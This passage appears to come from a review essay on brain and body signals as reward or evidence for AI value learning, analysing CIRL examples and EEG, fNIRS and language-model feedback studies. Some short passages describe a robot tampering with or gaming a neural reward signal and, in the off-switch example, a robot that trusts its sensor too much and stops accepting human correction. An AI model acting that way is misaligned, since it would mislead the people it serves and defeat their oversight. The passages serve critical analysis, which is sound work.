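The boldest proposals give behaviour little or no role. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* summarises a two-hour workshop at which sixteen researchers and specialists listed ways that neurotechnology could help with alignment. One of their six groups of ideas was to use brain–computer interfaces to create a "reward signal". In one version, all of humanity would wear devices that measure well-being, and developers would use the results in training. In the other, an AI system would present people with hypothetical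 actions and treat their live brain responses as its reward. Across the six groups, participants thought that the ideas with the most potential to help were also the least feasible and would take longest to develop. The rankings were quick and the write-up is explicitly preliminary, so this is weak evidence about feasibility.

The forum post *Neuroscience and Alignment* argues for decoding human values, or whatever generates them, "directly from the source". It calls the brain a working example of a value-aligned system and proposes studying it in the hope of avoiding tests that an AI system could pass by exploiting people's biases. This proposal is close to the third step of the argument, but the post is about understanding how the brain produces values, which is a much larger project than reading a signal from a headset.

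### Evidence about the reward, or part of it

Adding a signal to behaviour can mean two different things. In a CIRL game, a reading would be evidence about theta, and the robot would update its belief on it as it does on an action. Its objective would still be to maximise the person's reward. In Donoso's formula, the brain score is part of the objective, so a higher score is better in itself. The same is true of both versions of the workshop's reward signal. A robot that treats readings only as evidence has no direct reason to push them up. (Reward tampering is a danger mainly for the other kind.)

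Donoso also suggests giving more weight to ratings when brain activity indicates that the rater is confident. This use fits CIRL better because the signal helps the robot interpret behaviour. In the coffee example, a measure of attention would be evidence about beta, which the robot can't work out from a single choice of drink. If the measure showed that the person was concentrating, the robot might assume a beta of 5, and a single choice of coffee would raise its belief from 0.5 to 0.993. If it showed that they were distracted, the robot might assume a beta of 0.5, and the same choice would raise its belief only to 0.622.

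Measuring a person's state is less ambitious than reading their values from the brain, but it needs a weaker assumption. The signal only has to track how carefully the person is choosing, and the choice itself still shows what they prefer.

### Measurement is also inference

A robot with a sensor has to make two inferences. The first is from the signal to the person's state, which is the decoder's job. The second is from the state to the reward function. If z is the signal and m is the state, the probability of a signal given theta is

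P(z | θ) = Σ P(z | m) · P(m | θ)

where the sum runs over possible states. (This assumes that the preference affects the signal only through the state.) The robot then uses P(z | θ) in Bayes' rule, just as it uses the probability of an action given theta. The human model has not gone away, since P(m | θ) is an assumption about how a person with a given reward function feels.

Suppose a decoder detects whether a person is pleased with their coffee and is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that being pleased matches preferring coffee 81 per cent of the time, since people can be in a good mood for other reasons. The sensor as a whole is right when both inferences are right or when the two errors cancel:

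0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.748

So a decoder that is 90 per cent accurate gives a sensor that is right about preferences only 75 per cent of the time. Even a perfect decoder would raise this to no more than 81 per cent. The accuracy engineers report for detecting a state covers only the first inference.

Both inferences are difficult with brain data. Donoso notes that recordings are noisy and vary between people, and that inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is not straightforward. The ventral striatum, for example, is active when people predict a reward, but also when they make an effort, seek something new or confirm a rule in a reasoning task. Donoso suggests recording several regions at once to separate these explanations. That would help, but a portable EEG headset records mainly the outer layer of the brain and can't record the ventral striatum the way a scanner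 can.

The decoder also needs training examples labelled with the correct state, and the labels usually have to come from behaviour, such as a person's choices or what they say they feel. A decoder trained on choices learns to predict choices, including habitual ones. Fitting the same examples more accurately would make it better at predicting the habit.

### A habit and a sensor

The coffee example shows how much a sensor could add. With the same prior and beta as before, a single coffee raises the robot's belief that the person prefers coffee to 0.881. Now suppose that on 60 per cent of mornings the person takes coffee out of habit, whatever they prefer, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula on the rest. Someone who prefers coffee then takes it with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.952, and someone who prefers tea takes coffee with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.648. The correct belief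 after one coffee is

0.952 / (0.952 + 0.648) = 0.595

A robot that ignores the habit still believes 0.881, so it is far too confident.

Now give the robot a sensor that is right about the person's preference 75 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the habit. If the reading points to coffee, the belief from the sensor alone is 0.75. Combined with the cup and a correct model of the habit, it is

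(0.75 × 0.952) / (0.75 × 0.952 + 0.25 × 0.648) = 0.815

The last column of the table shows how often the robot would then serve the right drink if half of people preferred each drink and everyone had the coffee habit.

| What the robot uses | Belief after a coffee and a reading for coffee | Serves the right drink |
|---|---|---|
| The cup, ignoring habit | 0.881 | 65% |
| The cup, allowing for habit | 0.595 | 65% |
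| The sensor | 0.75 | 75% |
| Both, allowing for habit | 0.815 | 78% |
| Both, ignoring habit | 0.957 | 65% |

The sensor alone does better than behaviour alone here, as proponents of measurement would expect. A robot with a good model of the habit does slightly better still by using both, so it has no reason to discard the behaviour. But a robot that ignores the habit gains nothing from adding the sensor. It gives so much weight to the person's choice of cup that when the person takes coffee and the reading points to tea, it still assigns a probability of 0.711 to coffee and serves coffee. Adding a good signal to a bad human model can leave the robot's choices unchanged and make it more confident in them.

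The sensor's advantage also depends on how strong the habit is. Without any habit, copying the person's choice gives the right drink 88 per cent of the time, more often than following the sensor does. The sensor becomes more accurate than copying when habit determines more than about 34 per cent of choices. A robot that knows about the habit can also keep watching, and after ten coffees in a row its belief would be 0.979 without any sensor.

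All these figures assume that the sensor tracks preference. Suppose it instead tracks arousal, meaning how alert the person's body is. The caffeine in coffee could raise arousal equally in people who like coffee and people who prefer tea. The reading would then contain no information about which drink they prefer, so the correct belief from the sensor alone would be 0.5, but the robot's belief would be 0.75, rising to 0.996 after five such readings. If the robot relied on this sensor alone, it would serve the right drink only half the time, less often than if it copied the person's choice.

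The decoder may be reading arousal perfectly, but the assumption used to infer preference from arousal is wrong, and a better decoder would not correct it. Mistaking arousal for preference is a form of misspecification, just as ignoring a habit is.

The robot could instead try to make the behaviour more informative. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in a way that better fits the human model that a learning method assumes. In the coffee example, suppose that asking the person to stop and think reduced the share of habitual choices from 60 to 20 per cent. The correct belief after one coffee would then rise from 0.595 to 0.754, about as high as the sensor would take it. Donoso, citing Mineault and colleagues, says that brain data are worth having only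 if they are cheaper than behavioural data or contain information that behaviour can't reveal. When a simple question can interrupt a habit, brain data about that habit meet neither condition.

### How a sensor changes the game

A sensor would also make the human a worse teacher if they never saw its readings. They could no longer work out what the robot believes, so they might repeat a lesson it has already learned, or fail to correct a false conclusion it drew from a stray reading. Showing the human every reading would solve this in principle, if they could understand what the robot would conclude from it.

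A good enough sensor would also weaken the robot's reason to accept correction. In the first off-switch example, the robot was 60 per cent sure that its action was worth +10 and not −10. Suppose the human errs one time in ten, and the robot has a sensor that indicates whether the action is good and whose errors are unrelated to the human's. If the sensor is right 75 per cent of the time, the robot should wait whatever the reading is, because its chance of being wrong is at least 18 per cent. If the sensor is right 95 per cent of the time, the robot should never wait, because its chance of being wrong is at most about 7 per cent.

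When the sensor really is that accurate, this gives better results on average. But the robot would behave the same way if it wrongly believed the sensor was that accurate. A robot that mistook arousal for approval could stop asking people just when they needed to correct it.

### Whether internal data escapes the theorem

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that observing behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what a person wants from how rationally they pursue it. Brain data might seem to avoid this problem, since the robot would observe the process that produces the behaviour.

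A sensor can distinguish some people whose behaviour looks the same. Suppose one person prefers coffee and takes it from habit on 60 per cent of mornings, while another prefers tea and takes coffee from habit on 94.6 per cent of mornings. Both end up with coffee on 95.2 per cent of all mornings, so a robot that doesn't know how strong the habit is can't tell them apart, however long it watches them. A few weeks of readings from a sensor that is right 75 per cent of the time would almost certainly distinguish them, as long as its errors on different days were independent.

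But this works only if the robot knows that the sensor tracks preference. Without that assumption, the robot again can't tell whether the person likes coffee and the sensor responds to liking, or the person prefers tea but drinks coffee out of a very strong habit and the sensor responds to caffeine. Both explanations predict the same cups and the same readings.

The proof of the theorem also applies to internal data. If the robot has brain recordings as well as behaviour, then for any reward function, some planner would produce both. The opposite reward function still fits the data, because the robot can interpret the same brain activity as dislike instead of liking. No amount of recordings can rule out these explanations without a further assumption.

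Internal data can still help researchers find a sensible assumption. If a recording showed the person comparing two drinks before choosing, it would be strange to claim that they acted purely from habit. Researchers could also test whether activity in a brain region predicts choices in new situations or changes when the person is thirsty. Such evidence would make some accounts of the brain much more plausible than others, but it would not settle which process in the brain the robot should treat as the reward function.

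One of several candidates for measurement comes from a theory by the researcher Steven Byrnes, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes. The theory divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies goals and reward signals. A robot could try to measure the steering subsystem's signals, since they are literally rewards. Another candidate is activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that, according to Donoso, seems to value different kinds of goods on a common scale. Self-control affects this activity.

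These candidates could require different actions from the robot. Suppose someone has decided to give up sugar. Their steering subsystem may still reward a sweet taste, while the valuation that guides their choice favours black coffee. A robot with perfect access to both would still need to know which to follow when making the drink.

Commenters on *Neuroscience and Alignment* raised this objection. One distinguished two claims. The first is that values have a clean enough form in the brain for researchers to find them by looking. The second is that researchers can separate values from everything else once they have decided how, which leaves open what people mean by "values". The post's author replied that this was a hard technical problem, but that it did not require working out what justice is, only understanding what does and doesn't determine a person's values.

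The author is right that much of the work is technical, because nobody can choose sensibly between brain processes without knowing what they do. But the theorem is a reason to doubt that technical work alone could settle the choice. A reader of another forum post, *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, has favoured basing AI values on neuroscience since about 2010, and wrote that the project needs theories and insights, "not just experiment and data". For a robot meant to serve people, the theory would have to explain why one brain process rather than another represents what the person wants.

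## What brain and body signals have achieved as feedback

The signals that researchers have given to learning machines show whether a person noticed an error, how the brain responds while a machine performs well or badly, or whether someone is about to call a picture satisfactory. This information is much narrower than a reading of what someone values. In most of the experiments, researchers record people who are watching, reading or playing, label each stretch of the recording, and train a decoder to predict the labels. The decoder's output then changes what a robot or a language model learns or produces.

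A decoder that works only on people whose data it was trained on needs a calibration session for every new user. To check whether a decoder works on new people, researchers train it on all participants but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each participant.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, describe two earlier systems that used faces. DQN-TAMER (2018) treated decoded emotions such as "happy" and "sad" as positive or negative reward. EMPATHIC, which Yuchen Cui and colleagues presented in 2020, used facial expressions and gestures to update a machine's policy. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), points out that some methods of this kind ask people to adjust their expressions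 deliberately. A smile made for the robot is a message that it has to interpret like any other deliberate action. Relying on facial expressions also excludes people who can't move their faces freely. Brain signals could avoid both problems.

### Noticing an error

An error-related potential is a brief change in a person's EEG when they perceive an error, their own or a machine's. It occurs automatically in response to sights, sounds and touch, so a decoder trained on one task might work on another.

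Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, 2020) tested EEG feedback with five people who watched a program play three simple games, including a maze. The program moved every 1.5 seconds, and each move was labeled correct or incorrect. The researchers trained the EEG decoder on one game and used it on another without retraining.

In the simplest version, the program lost reward whenever the decoder detected an error potential, so someone had to watch every move. In a version that needed less feedback, people watched a set of games before training began, and the researchers used the Boltzmann formula to estimate from the decoded labels how good each move was. This method still needs a model of the human, even though nobody presses a button. Xu and colleagues report that the program learned 2.25 times as fast with this feedback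 and needed 76 per cent fewer requests for it.

They also reduced the weight of the feedback during training, from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240, to limit the damage from wrong labels. This matters more as the program improves, because a larger share of the moves flagged as errors are then correct. Suppose a decoder catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 20 per cent of correct moves. If 20 moves in 100 are errors, it flags 16 of them and 16 of the 80 correct moves, so half its flags are wrong. Once the program makes only 5 errors in 100 moves, the decoder flags 4 errors and 19 correct moves, so 83 per cent of its flags are wrong.

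More recently, in *ERP-XTTN*, Wyman and Hirshfield (2026) used public recordings to compare five decoders on people they had not been trained on. They used only three electrodes and a filtering method that would also work live. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a decoder gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct action. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect decoder scores 1. The best decoder, a small neural network called EEGNet, scored 0.858 on a dataset of 11 people and 0.792 on one of 6. Scores varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. All five decoders did better with more electrodes.

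When Wyman and Hirshfield's decoder raised a false alarm, the average brain response looked like a weaker version of the response to a real error. Some of these alarms may therefore reflect a real experience, such as surprise at a correct action, but they would still mislead a robot that took them for disapproval.

Wyman and Hirshfield also tested recordings of 40 people making their own mistakes, on which the best decoder scored 0.869. A robot could use this signal to help interpret behaviour, rather than as a substitute for observing it. If someone wants coffee but presses the button for tea, an error potential right afterwards would be evidence of a slip. But if only 5 per cent of button presses are slips and the decoder has the error rates assumed above, a flagged press is still 83 per cent likely to be deliberate. The robot should probably ask before pouring, but it shouldn't assume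 that the person wanted the other drink.

### Robot arms and replayed recordings

Two robot studies from 2025 used error potentials in harder tasks. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), a simulated arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting obstacles such as a cereal box and a bottle. The researchers trained EEGNet on recordings of 12 people, leaving out one person at a time. Its accuracy was between 70 and 90 per cent for most people, but only slightly better than chance for some. At each step the arm received a reward of 1 minus the probability of an error potential, combined with the reward for the task itself.

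The study compared this with training the arm on two rewards that did not use EEG. The sparse reward depended only on success and collisions, while the dense reward also counted how closely the arm followed an ideal path. Late in training, the success rate was 0.39 with EEG, 0.00 with the sparse reward and 0.54 with the dense reward. Kim and colleagues call the EEG result comparable to the dense reward, which is generous given the difference of 0.15. The EEG-trained arm's paths were no more efficient than those of the sparse-reward arm (0.59 against 0.60), although they stayed somewhat closer to the ideal path.

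A second study, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight of the EEG feedback. If p is the decoded probability of an error, the reward at each step was

task reward + α · (0.5 − p)

With α at 0.3, an 80 per cent probability of an error lowers the reward by 0.09. As before, the simulated arm had to move an object around obstacles, and the decoder was EEGNet, trained on data from 12 people with one left out at a time.

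| Weight α | Success rate | Spread | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No EEG | 0.22 | ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The arm succeeded more often with EEG than without it at the best weight, but less often at the highest weight. Kim and colleagues suggest that too much feedback amplifies the noise in the signal and makes the arm overcautious, which would fit the low number of collisions at 0.5. But the spreads are larger than the differences between the rows. A spread of 0.45 around an average of 0.37 is close to the largest possible, so most results must have been near-complete success or near-complete failure. The paper reports no significance test, and picking the best of five weights after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the benefit.

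The best weight also differs between experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis on the pick-and-place experiment, the highest of three weights, 0.7, gave the best results. The task and the reward formula were different, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but using the best weight from one study in the other might have made the robot perform worse.

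A more serious problem is that nobody watched either simulated arm. The EEG came from a public dataset in which 12 people had watched a different robot, and the researchers replayed it while the simulated arms learned. For this to work as feedback, a recording of someone noticing an error has to play when the simulated arm makes one. The paper on feedback weights says the recordings "are streamed sequentially" through the decoder, but it doesn't explain how the researchers matched them to the arm's actions.

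If a program matched the EEG to the arm's actions, it must already have classified which actions were errors, and the EEG only added noise to those classifications. If nothing matched them, the feedback was unrelated to what the arm was doing, and the higher success rate needs another explanation. In both cases, the arm did not learn from a person's assessment of its actions. The experiments are useful tests of how much noise a learning algorithm can tolerate, but much weaker evidence that a person's brain can teach a robot arm.

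### Blood oxygen while watching a machine

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, or fNIRS, uses a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the brain and detects changes in blood oxygen. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the response arrives 5 to 7 seconds late, and by then a robot may have taken several more actions.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recruited 25 people, who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and Flappy Bird, a game about flying a bird between pipes. In the watching conditions, a program played well until a random point and then began choosing bad actions. The decoder received windows of about 5 to 7 seconds and had to classify performance as either good or bad, or as good, poor or worst. The researchers scored it with F1, which is high only if the decoder finds most cases of a class and is usually right when it predicts that class.

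These are the average scores over the six combinations of task and role:

| Decoder tested on | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after calibration | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The decoder did no better than guessing on new people. Santaniello and colleagues report that calibrating it with about 20 per cent of each new person's data raised the average scores by 17 per cent for two classes and 41 per cent for three, relative to a very low start. The scores for the separate conditions agree with the three-class figure but imply an increase of about 13 per cent for two classes. After calibration, the two-class decoder was still only about five points better than chance.

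Decoders trained and tested on a single person did much better, scoring 0.79 for two classes and 0.75 for three, but none worked on anyone else. The researchers also trained decoders to estimate how far each action was from a good one. These explained about 80 per cent of the variation for people in the training data. For new people, in the only condition where calibration helped enough to be useful, they explained 1 per cent before calibration and 23 per cent after it. The brain signal therefore seems to contain information about performance, but in a form that differs from person to person.

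The July 2026 study by Santaniello, Brower and colleagues put the decoder to work. They took the recordings of 21 people who had watched or steered the robot arm and used them to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube and place it. Nobody gave live feedback, but here each stretch of brain signal did belong to a known robot action. The decoder's output could enter the learning algorithm in three places:

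- the reward for an action
- the Q-value, which is the algorithm's estimate of how good the action is in the long run
- the priority of a stored experience, which determines how often the algorithm learns from it again

In each case, the algorithm takes a typical value for the class that the decoder predicts, multiplies it by the decoder's confidence, and adds the result to the action's Q-value. Suppose an action's current Q-value is 2, good actions have an average Q-value of 3, and the decoder classifies this action as good with 70 per cent confidence. The Q-value then becomes 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1, before any further scaling.

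The baseline arm learned from the same recorded movements without the brain signal. Adjusting the Q-values gave a consistent improvement over this baseline, and adjusting the priorities gave a modest one. Adjusting the reward, as both EEG robot studies did, had little or no effect. When the researchers deliberately added noise to the decoder's output, the advantage from adjusting the Q-values shrank as the noise increased. This is good evidence that the advantage came from the information in the decoder's output and not from a side effect of the method. The signal helped most when the arm received it at the start of training, and it stopped helping once the arm could do the task reasonably often.

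Santaniello and colleagues trained this decoder on data from all the available participants, so their result does not show whether it works for new users. They leave the comparison with other kinds of human feedback to future work. They also did not include a baseline robot that received the experimenters' labels directly. It would probably have learned at least as fast, since the decoder was only trained to recover those labels.

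### Reading film reviews

EEG has also served as feedback for a language model. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) aimed to make a small model, GPT-2-large, write more positive film reviews. It used an existing dataset of EEG and eye-movement recordings from 12 people reading 400 sentences from reviews.

Harada and Oseki paired each positive sentence with neutral and negative ones and trained a decoder to give the positive sentence the higher score. The decoder was a language model, Llama-3-8B, which received the text of each sentence and the EEG for each word. They then used the decoder's choices in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to make the preferred text in each pair more likely, without a separate reward model.

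| What the decoder received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text alone | 79.3% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

The comparison with noise shows that the improvement didn't come merely from giving the decoder more numbers. But the EEG added only 3.6 points to the decoder's score from the words alone. The researchers tested the decoder on sentences that weren't in its training data, but they don't report testing it on new readers.

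They then trained GPT-2 on three versions of the feedback: the decoder's choices, the choices of the text-only decoder, and explicit human ratings. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which outputs were more positive. The model trained with EEG did about as well as the one trained on human ratings, or slightly better.

The EEG feedback did match the human ratings, but on a small and easy task. The ratings covered few sentences, and all 506 pairs in the comparison came from combining 22 positive sentences with 23 others. Text-only feedback performed similarly, so a model can match human ratings on this task without brain data. The EEG version also needed explicit labels to train its decoder. It might reduce labeling later, if people can read new text without rating it.

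This experiment also used "preference" in an unusual sense, because the decoder learned which sentence was more positive, regardless of what the reader thought of it. Someone who enjoys a scathing review would produce the same label as someone who hates one. After training on all the available pairs, the model tended to turn even hostile openings into praise. For example, it answered "Absolutely!" to a prompt that began by asking whether we really need a 77-minute film to tell us something.

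### Satisfaction and subjective value

A robot in a CIRL game would need to know how much a person values something, not only whether they noticed an error or read a cheerful sentence. Donoso describes a link between value and activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but that link doesn't guarantee that a decoder can read how much someone values one thing at one moment.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, tried to read single judgements of satisfaction from EEG. Ten people looked at pictures that an AI model had made from written prompts, pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied, then rated each picture again. The decoders used the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press. The best decoder, a large network that other researchers had pretrained on many EEG recordings, agreed with people's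 own ratings 80.7 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent.

The signal probably didn't come from the hand movement. Accuracy was highest between two and one seconds before the press. Removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas made the least difference, while removing the frontal ones lowered accuracy most, to 75.9 per cent. The decoder may still have picked up not only satisfaction but also visual differences between good and faulty pictures. A model that predicted the ratings from the pictures alone would have helped separate the two, as the text-only decoder did for the film reviews.

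The figure of 80.7 per cent also applies only to clear cases, because the researchers dropped every trial in which the two ratings disagreed. People are least consistent when they are nearly indifferent, which is when a single button press is a poor guide and a brain signal could add the most. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much someone prefers one picture to another. Zhang and colleagues say that performance is still limited without calibration for each person.

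They also used the decoder in a loop. If it classified the person as dissatisfied, a language model criticised the picture and rewrote the prompt to generate a new one, up to five times. Five people rated the results for seven image generators. With GPT-4o's image generator, for example, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 65 per cent on the first attempt to 92 per cent.

However, there was no control in which the language model improved the pictures without EEG. Extra attempts alone raise the chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 65 per cent chance of producing a satisfactory picture, two attempts would produce at least one 88 per cent of the time, and three attempts 96 per cent. The decoder signalled when to stop, and the experiment doesn't show how much better this was than making a fixed number of attempts. Even an imperfect stop signal could be valuable for the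 users Zhang and colleagues have in mind, who can't speak or press a button.

### Where the labels come from

With no direct record of what people thought or felt, the researchers had to take the labels for these decoders from somewhere else.

| Signal | What people did | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Error potentials | Watched a game or a robot | Whether the action counted as an error in the experiment |
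| fNIRS | Watched or steered a machine | How close the machine's behaviour was to near-optimal |
| EEG during reading | Read film reviews | Sentiment labels in an existing collection |
| EEG before a rating | Judged pictures | The button the person pressed |

In the first three rows, the labels describe the machine or the text, and the researchers assume that the person agreed. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the labels may not reflect participants' true judgement. Suppose a robot takes a longer route to stay clear of a vase. If the labels come from a near-optimal policy that ignores the vase, this action is labelled as poor, but the person watching may be relieved. The decoder would then learn to treat relief as a sign of bad performance, and more data would only reinforce the mistake, as with a wrong human model.

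Kim and colleagues motivated the pick-and-place study with this kind of preference. They argue that people usually want a robot to keep its distance from obstacles, even if that takes longer. But they trained their decoder on recordings of people watching a different robot make unexpected errors. The training data included no examples of how people feel about a narrow gap between an arm and a bottle.

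A decoder can also get the labels right for the wrong reason. In the fNIRS study, the worst robot behaviour included sudden, unnatural movements and dropped or thrown blocks, and the worst lunar landers crashed, so a decoder could score well by detecting that someone was startled. Such a decoder would miss a robot that smoothly put the block in the wrong place, and it might penalise one that made an abrupt but useful movement.

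The score against the labels can also understate a decoder's accuracy. If a decoder reads a person's judgement correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the person agrees with the label only 80 per cent of the time, the decoder will match the label in just 74 per cent of cases, provided the two kinds of error are independent. The researchers couldn't tell from this score whether the mismatches came mostly from the decoder or from the labels.

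The picture experiment avoids the first problem by asking the people themselves. But it treats their button presses as the correct answers, so any mismatch between the decoder's output and the button counts as the decoder's error. If someone pressed "satisfied" out of habit or politeness while their brain activity showed disappointment, a decoder that detected the disappointment would be marked wrong. This kind of experiment can show how closely a brain signal approximates a stated choice, but not that the signal is better than a stated choice, which is the claim behind the proposal to measure human state.

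### The comparison that is missing

Testing that claim would require comparing a brain signal with inference from behaviour in the same people on the same task. No such study has turned up so far.

The closest comparison is in a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether error potentials were better feedback than key presses. They asked online workers to watch a program move through a maze and press one key for each correct move and another for each wrong one. They collected 281 responses at three speeds and excluded workers who had labelled fewer than half of the moves.

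| Time between moves | Correct moves labelled correctly | Wrong moves labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 74.1% | 53.4% |
| 1.0 second | 69.8% | 52.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 56.4% | 21.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the EEG labels were more accurate. But those labels came from five volunteers in a laboratory, while the key presses came from anonymous workers at home, many of whom responded so rarely that the researchers excluded them. The speed of the moves also put the key presses at a disadvantage, since most workers said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds per move, or longer, to label everything correctly. The result suggests that brain signals have an advantage when events move too fast for people to respond, for example in a car, but it is weak evidence about tasks in which people have time to act.

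A key press is also an explicit label rather than the ordinary behaviour a CIRL robot learns from. None of these experiments compared a decoder with such a robot, let alone with one that allows for a person's habits and false beliefs.

Some of the data for such a comparison already exist. In the fNIRS study, people steered the robot arm with a game controller while the headband recorded their brain activity, so the actions and the brain signals come from the same people at the same moments. Researchers could run IRL on the controller movements and the decoder on the fNIRS signal, and see which estimates the goal better. The experimenters assigned that goal, so they know the right answer, as the designers of the Minecraft study knew the blueprint. For preferences that nobody assigned, researchers would have to check both methods against something neither had learned from, such as what the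 same person chooses later with more time and better information.

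## Whether a measured state is what a person wants

Even with a perfect decoder, designers would have to decide which process in a person's brain the robot should read. Someone trying to cut down on coffee may crave a cup, enjoy it only a little, find that it tastes exactly as expected, and think afterwards that they should have had water.

### Pleasure and choice

Modern economists infer the utility of an outcome from choices, by which they mean the weight the outcome has in a person's decisions. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used the word to mean pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the economists' concept decision utility and Bentham's experienced utility. IRL estimates decision utility, while a sensor for pleasure would measure experienced utility.

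In one example, a man with profound amnesia has two toasters, and one gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. A robot that looked only at his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him. A robot that could measure his pain would learn from a single shock that they are not, but anyone who heard him gasp could learn this too.

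People with normal memories can also choose against their own experience. In one study, patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and rated the whole procedure later. The average of the worst moment and the final moments predicted the rating well (a correlation of 0.67), but the length of the procedure barely correlated with it (0.03). In a second study, with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly chosen half of them. That minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before it. The patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

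Suppose a patient's pain is 4, 6 and 8 in three successive minutes. The total is 18, and the average of the peak and the end is 8. An extra minute at 2 raises the total to 20 but lowers that average to 5. A robot that minimises total measured pain would choose the short procedure, while one that learns from what patients choose to repeat would choose the long one, because people generally choose the episode they remember as better.

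Kahneman and colleagues think the memory is misleading, and they note that when someone draws people's attention to duration, they agree it matters. But they apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". Pain is an obvious criterion for judging a medical procedure but a much poorer one for judging marathon training, and a robot can't determine from a pain sensor which kind of case it is in.

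### Liking and wanting

Pleasure is also easy to confuse with craving. Until the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge shared the common view that dopamine produces pleasure. He recounts in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* how experiments on rats overturned that view. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the experimenters judged how much rats liked a taste from their immediate reactions to it. Changing dopamine did not reliably change those reactions. But *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes how rats with more dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, while rats with less dopamine do the opposite.

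Researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the urge to get it. They put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary desire. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that an ordinary desire has a goal the person could state, while "wanting" is triggered by cues, such as the smell of coffee, and its strength depends on the current state of the dopamine system.

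"Wanting" and "liking" usually go together, but they can separate in addiction. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes addicts who still intensely "want" a drug long after it has stopped giving them pleasure, even though they know it harms them. A robot guided by "wanting" would keep supplying the drug. "Wanting" might also be easier to detect, since it depends on larger and more robust brain systems than "liking" does.

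*Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility ('liking') and decision utility ('wanting')* matches "liking" with experienced utility and "wanting" with decision utility. The match is useful but inexact, because people sometimes decide against a craving. Someone who badly wants a cigarette but decides not to light it still has a strong "wanting" signal.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) prefers "liking" as the target, on the intuition that people value what they enjoy more than what they only feel compelled to do. Sotala calls this a preliminary conjecture, and an experiment described in the same paper gives a reason for caution. Rats normally dislike very salty food, but when they are short of salt they start "wanting" it before they have tasted it in that condition. A robot that waited for signs of "liking" would detect the change only after the rat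 had already begun to want the salt.

Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, doubts that pleasure and motivation are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory that a single specification of a goal explains both why an animal works for it and why getting it feels good. If so, pleasure and motivation should agree in most cases, but Rolls accepts that cues can come to motivate behavior on their own and that this contributes to addiction. A designer would still need a rule for cases where pleasure and motivation differ.

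### A signal for learning

Dopamine also fits a description from reinforcement learning. Zhu (2025), in *When Should Neural Data Inform Welfare?*, uses the standard formula for a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is what the learner expected from its previous situation, and V(s′) is what it expects from the new one. Unexpected rewards cause a burst of dopamine. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the burst comes at the cue, and the reward itself causes little or no response. If the reward then fails to arrive, dopamine dips.

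If a person's morning coffee is worth 1 to them and they expect exactly that, the prediction error when they drink it is 1 − 1 = 0. If they had expected only 0.2, the error would be 0.8. A perfect decoder of this signal would read zero every morning for a person who loves their coffee and always gets it. A robot trying to raise the reading could make the person expect a bad cup. The signal is useful to the brain because it shows where expectations were wrong, but it doesn't measure how good the morning was.

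### The brain's reward function as a target

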